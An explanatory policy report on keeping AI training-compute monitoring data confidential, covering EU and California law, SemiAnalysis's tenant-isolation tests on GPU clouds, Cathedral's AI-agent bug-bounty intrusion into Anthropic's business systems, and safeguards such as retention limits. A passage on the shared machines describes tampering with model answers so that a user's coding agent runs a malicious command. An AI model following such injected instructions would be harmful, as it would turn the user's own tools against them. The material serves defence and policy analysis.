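Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers. They must protect this data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it.

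This duty covers several facts that a workload monitor would want. Providers of general-purpose models must normally document the amount of computation used in training, the training time and the energy consumption, and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. Article 78 does not prevent investigators from obtaining the information or authorities from sharing it with one another. The exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive also still apply, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

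California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish documents, such as safety frameworks and reports on new models. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

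The state also receives confidential material, including reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. SB 53 exempts these from California's public records law. Officials may still pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, though they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. California's rules for officials lack the EU's duty to delete data, which would be useful because each transfer creates another copy to guard.

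### Isolation failures at AI clouds

A duty of confidentiality helps little if other customers can get at the information on the holder's computers. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 companies for this weakness while preparing its ratings of "neoclouds" (specialised GPU clouds). Nanos and colleagues checked whether the software was up to date and properly configured by the provider, then used publicly known flaws to try to cross the boundaries between customers. They developed no new attacks, and some of the flaws had been public for more than three years.

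The most relevant failure concerned a monitoring system. One provider gave the testers a dashboard that showed their own four machines and, by mistake, another customer's. The provider corrected the display, but the testers then found that the key behind their dashboard could read the logs and measurements of every customer. These included banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The measurements showed:

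- how busy each GPU was and how much data passed between GPUs
- how much storage each directory used
- the names of projects and jobs
- the number of requests to language models and how quickly the models began to answer
- the customers of companies that resold the provider's GPUs.

This system held much of the telemetry that a workload monitor would collect, and the provider had separated customers only on the screen.

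Another provider ran several customers' jobs on the same machines using vCluster, software that gives each customer its own control panel for a shared cluster. Some of the software was more than two years out of date, and the machines' control services were reachable from the internet. The testers took an afternoon to build an attack that let one customer run programs in another's account.

A company that answers prompts for the public shared those machines. Nanos and colleagues warn that an attacker could have read the prompts and changed the answers to make a user's coding agent run a malicious command. vCluster's developer replied in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had ignored its documentation, as SemiAnalysis had also reported. That makes the developer less to blame, but customers would have been just as exposed.

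Network mistakes exposed customers elsewhere. On one cluster, the testers' four machines could list 80 machines on the fast internal network, though they could not reach one another over it. On several other services, the testers broke out of a container, a lightweight way to separate programs, and gained full control of the virtual machine it ran in. The virtual machine gave other customers a second layer of protection, and the testers did not try to break out of it.

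The report's headline is stronger than its published evidence. Nanos and colleagues do not count how many providers had each flaw or name the vulnerable ones, so readers cannot check whether "most" is right. The providers chose which clusters to supply. One said its cluster had not finished the usual checks before customer use, so the results may look worse than ordinary service. Others may have supplied unusually well-prepared machines. The testers demonstrated taking over another account only between two accounts they controlled. SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry and promotes its own testing tool in the article.

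Even so, the findings are good evidence that serious failures occur, because the testers reproduced the failures and the providers either confirmed the repairs or let the testers verify them. According to Nanos and colleagues, the largest AI developers already take precautions by renting bare-metal clusters and generally giving the operator only read access to the developer's own systems. A smaller customer may lack both the staff and the bargaining power to demand this.

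### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic invites researchers to look for flaws and rewards them for what they find. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' business software, which neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has publicly named.

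According to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, Cathedral's draft report listed meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic user account records, but said the agents had not reached users' conversations, source code or weights.

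The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Cathedral presented it as a warning that ordinary office software can expose even the most advanced companies, and said it had accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

Their accounts of the attack's speed also differ. Cathedral reported that its agents broke in within 12 hours, but Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* concludes that the 12 hours cover only the successful phase. That makes the attack less spectacular, but an attacker who needs a few extra days still gets the data.

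Anthropic's defences partly worked. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. The company had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It also switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report. The same report quotes Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's draft for the Washington Post. He considered the problems significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

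Cathedral sells security products and benefits from a dramatic story, while Anthropic has an interest in a reassuring one, but both agree that the agents read internal business records. That matters here because secrets about a model also exist outside the systems that hold its weights. Staff discuss cluster sizes and launch dates in meetings and chat messages, and a regulator's staff would do the same with the reports they received. An agency could secure its database of training runs and still leak the main facts through a tool that transcribes its meetings.

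### What a thief would gain from monitoring records

The damage from a theft depends on what the monitor has kept. The table uses the earlier examples and assumes eight bytes for each total, four bytes for each power reading, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection for the copying times.

| Stolen records | Size | Time to copy | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily totals for 100 customers over 90 days | 72 kilobytes | Almost none | Who is training at what scale, and roughly what it costs |
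| Power of 38,000 accelerators every second for 90 days | 1.2 terabytes | 16 minutes | The full schedule of a run, its interruptions, and hints about the model's design |
| A million stored sessions of prompts and answers | 200 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes | Business plans, program code, personal details and perhaps passwords |

**Totals** reveal the least about any one company, but a central collection of them would be valuable. A cloud provider knows only its own customers' totals. A regulator that received them from every provider, or anyone who broke into its systems, could see which developers were expanding and which had stopped. The file would also be small enough to email, so software that watches for unusually large transfers would miss it.

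The detail that telemetry adds loses much of its value once the model is on sale, although hints about the model's design may remain useful for longer. Keeping project names and account details in a separate system would make stolen telemetry harder to interpret, but the largest runs would still be easy to recognise from their size.

**Retained prompts** are the most dangerous of the three to store. They can contain details, such as an employee's health problem, that stay sensitive for years after a training schedule is out of date. They can also contain passwords that open other systems, so one theft may lead to several more. If a vendor's 30-day store of prompts is moved into customers' own accounts, a thief must break into many accounts instead of one, unless a single key or tool can read them all.

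### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retention limits | Reduce what a thief finds | A thief who stays can copy new records |
| Separation of duties | Stops one person or key from opening everything | Separate keys may depend on the same software |
| Access logs | Help the holder notice misuse and measure the damage | The thief may already have a copy |
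| Liability | Gives the holder a reason to be careful and may compensate victims | Money does not restore a secret |

Retention limits are the most reliable of these, because a deleted record can't be stolen. If a monitor keeps telemetry for 30 days, an intruder who copies everything once gets 30 days of it. With the 365-day default of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the intruder would get about 12 times as much. The advantage shrinks if the intruder stays unnoticed. After 60 more days of copying, the intruder would have 90 days of telemetry with the 30-day limit and 425 with the 365-day default. The limit also has to cover backups and copies sent to other agencies.

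Separation of duties would have helped most with the shared dashboard. If each customer's key could read only that customer's records, the testers' key would have exposed nobody else's. For a central store, a regulator could go further and require two keys to open a customer's detailed records, one held by its own staff and the other by an independent body. If a thief had a 2% chance of stealing each key in a year, and the two thefts were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 0.04%. In practice the risks are related, because both organisations may use the same cloud or office software, which is the kind of shared tool Cathedral's agents used to get in.

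Access logs work best when someone reads them quickly and an intruder cannot alter them. Anthropic's monitoring flagged part of the intrusion in time to end it that day. Anthropic also complained that Cathedral had not disclosed everything, which suggests that it could check Cathedral's account against its own records. Without such records, a company must rely on the intruder to say what was taken. But logs can also reveal secrets, since a list of the files an inspector opened may show which developer is under investigation.

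Liability is the weakest protection against a careless holder. Under the US statute, a court can award the owner its actual losses plus any additional gains the wrongdoer made, and can add up to twice that amount if the wrongdoer acted wilfully and maliciously. A $50 million loss could lead to an award of $150 million. But the statute is aimed at people who wrongfully acquire, use or disclose a secret. A provider whose poor security let a hacker in may have done none of these. The customer would then be left with a claim for breach of contract, subject to the contract's cap on liability.

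The hacker is often anonymous or abroad. American law also makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government (WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces the statute), but prosecutors have to identify and catch the thief. Suing a regulator is difficult too, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover the lawful activities of government bodies. A separate criminal law punishes federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority. It may deter deliberate leaks but does little to prevent those caused by bad software.

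A monitoring law or contract could partly correct this by setting a fixed payment for each customer whose records leak, whether or not the customer can prove a loss. The holder would then owe more in a leak for each additional customer whose records it had chosen to keep.
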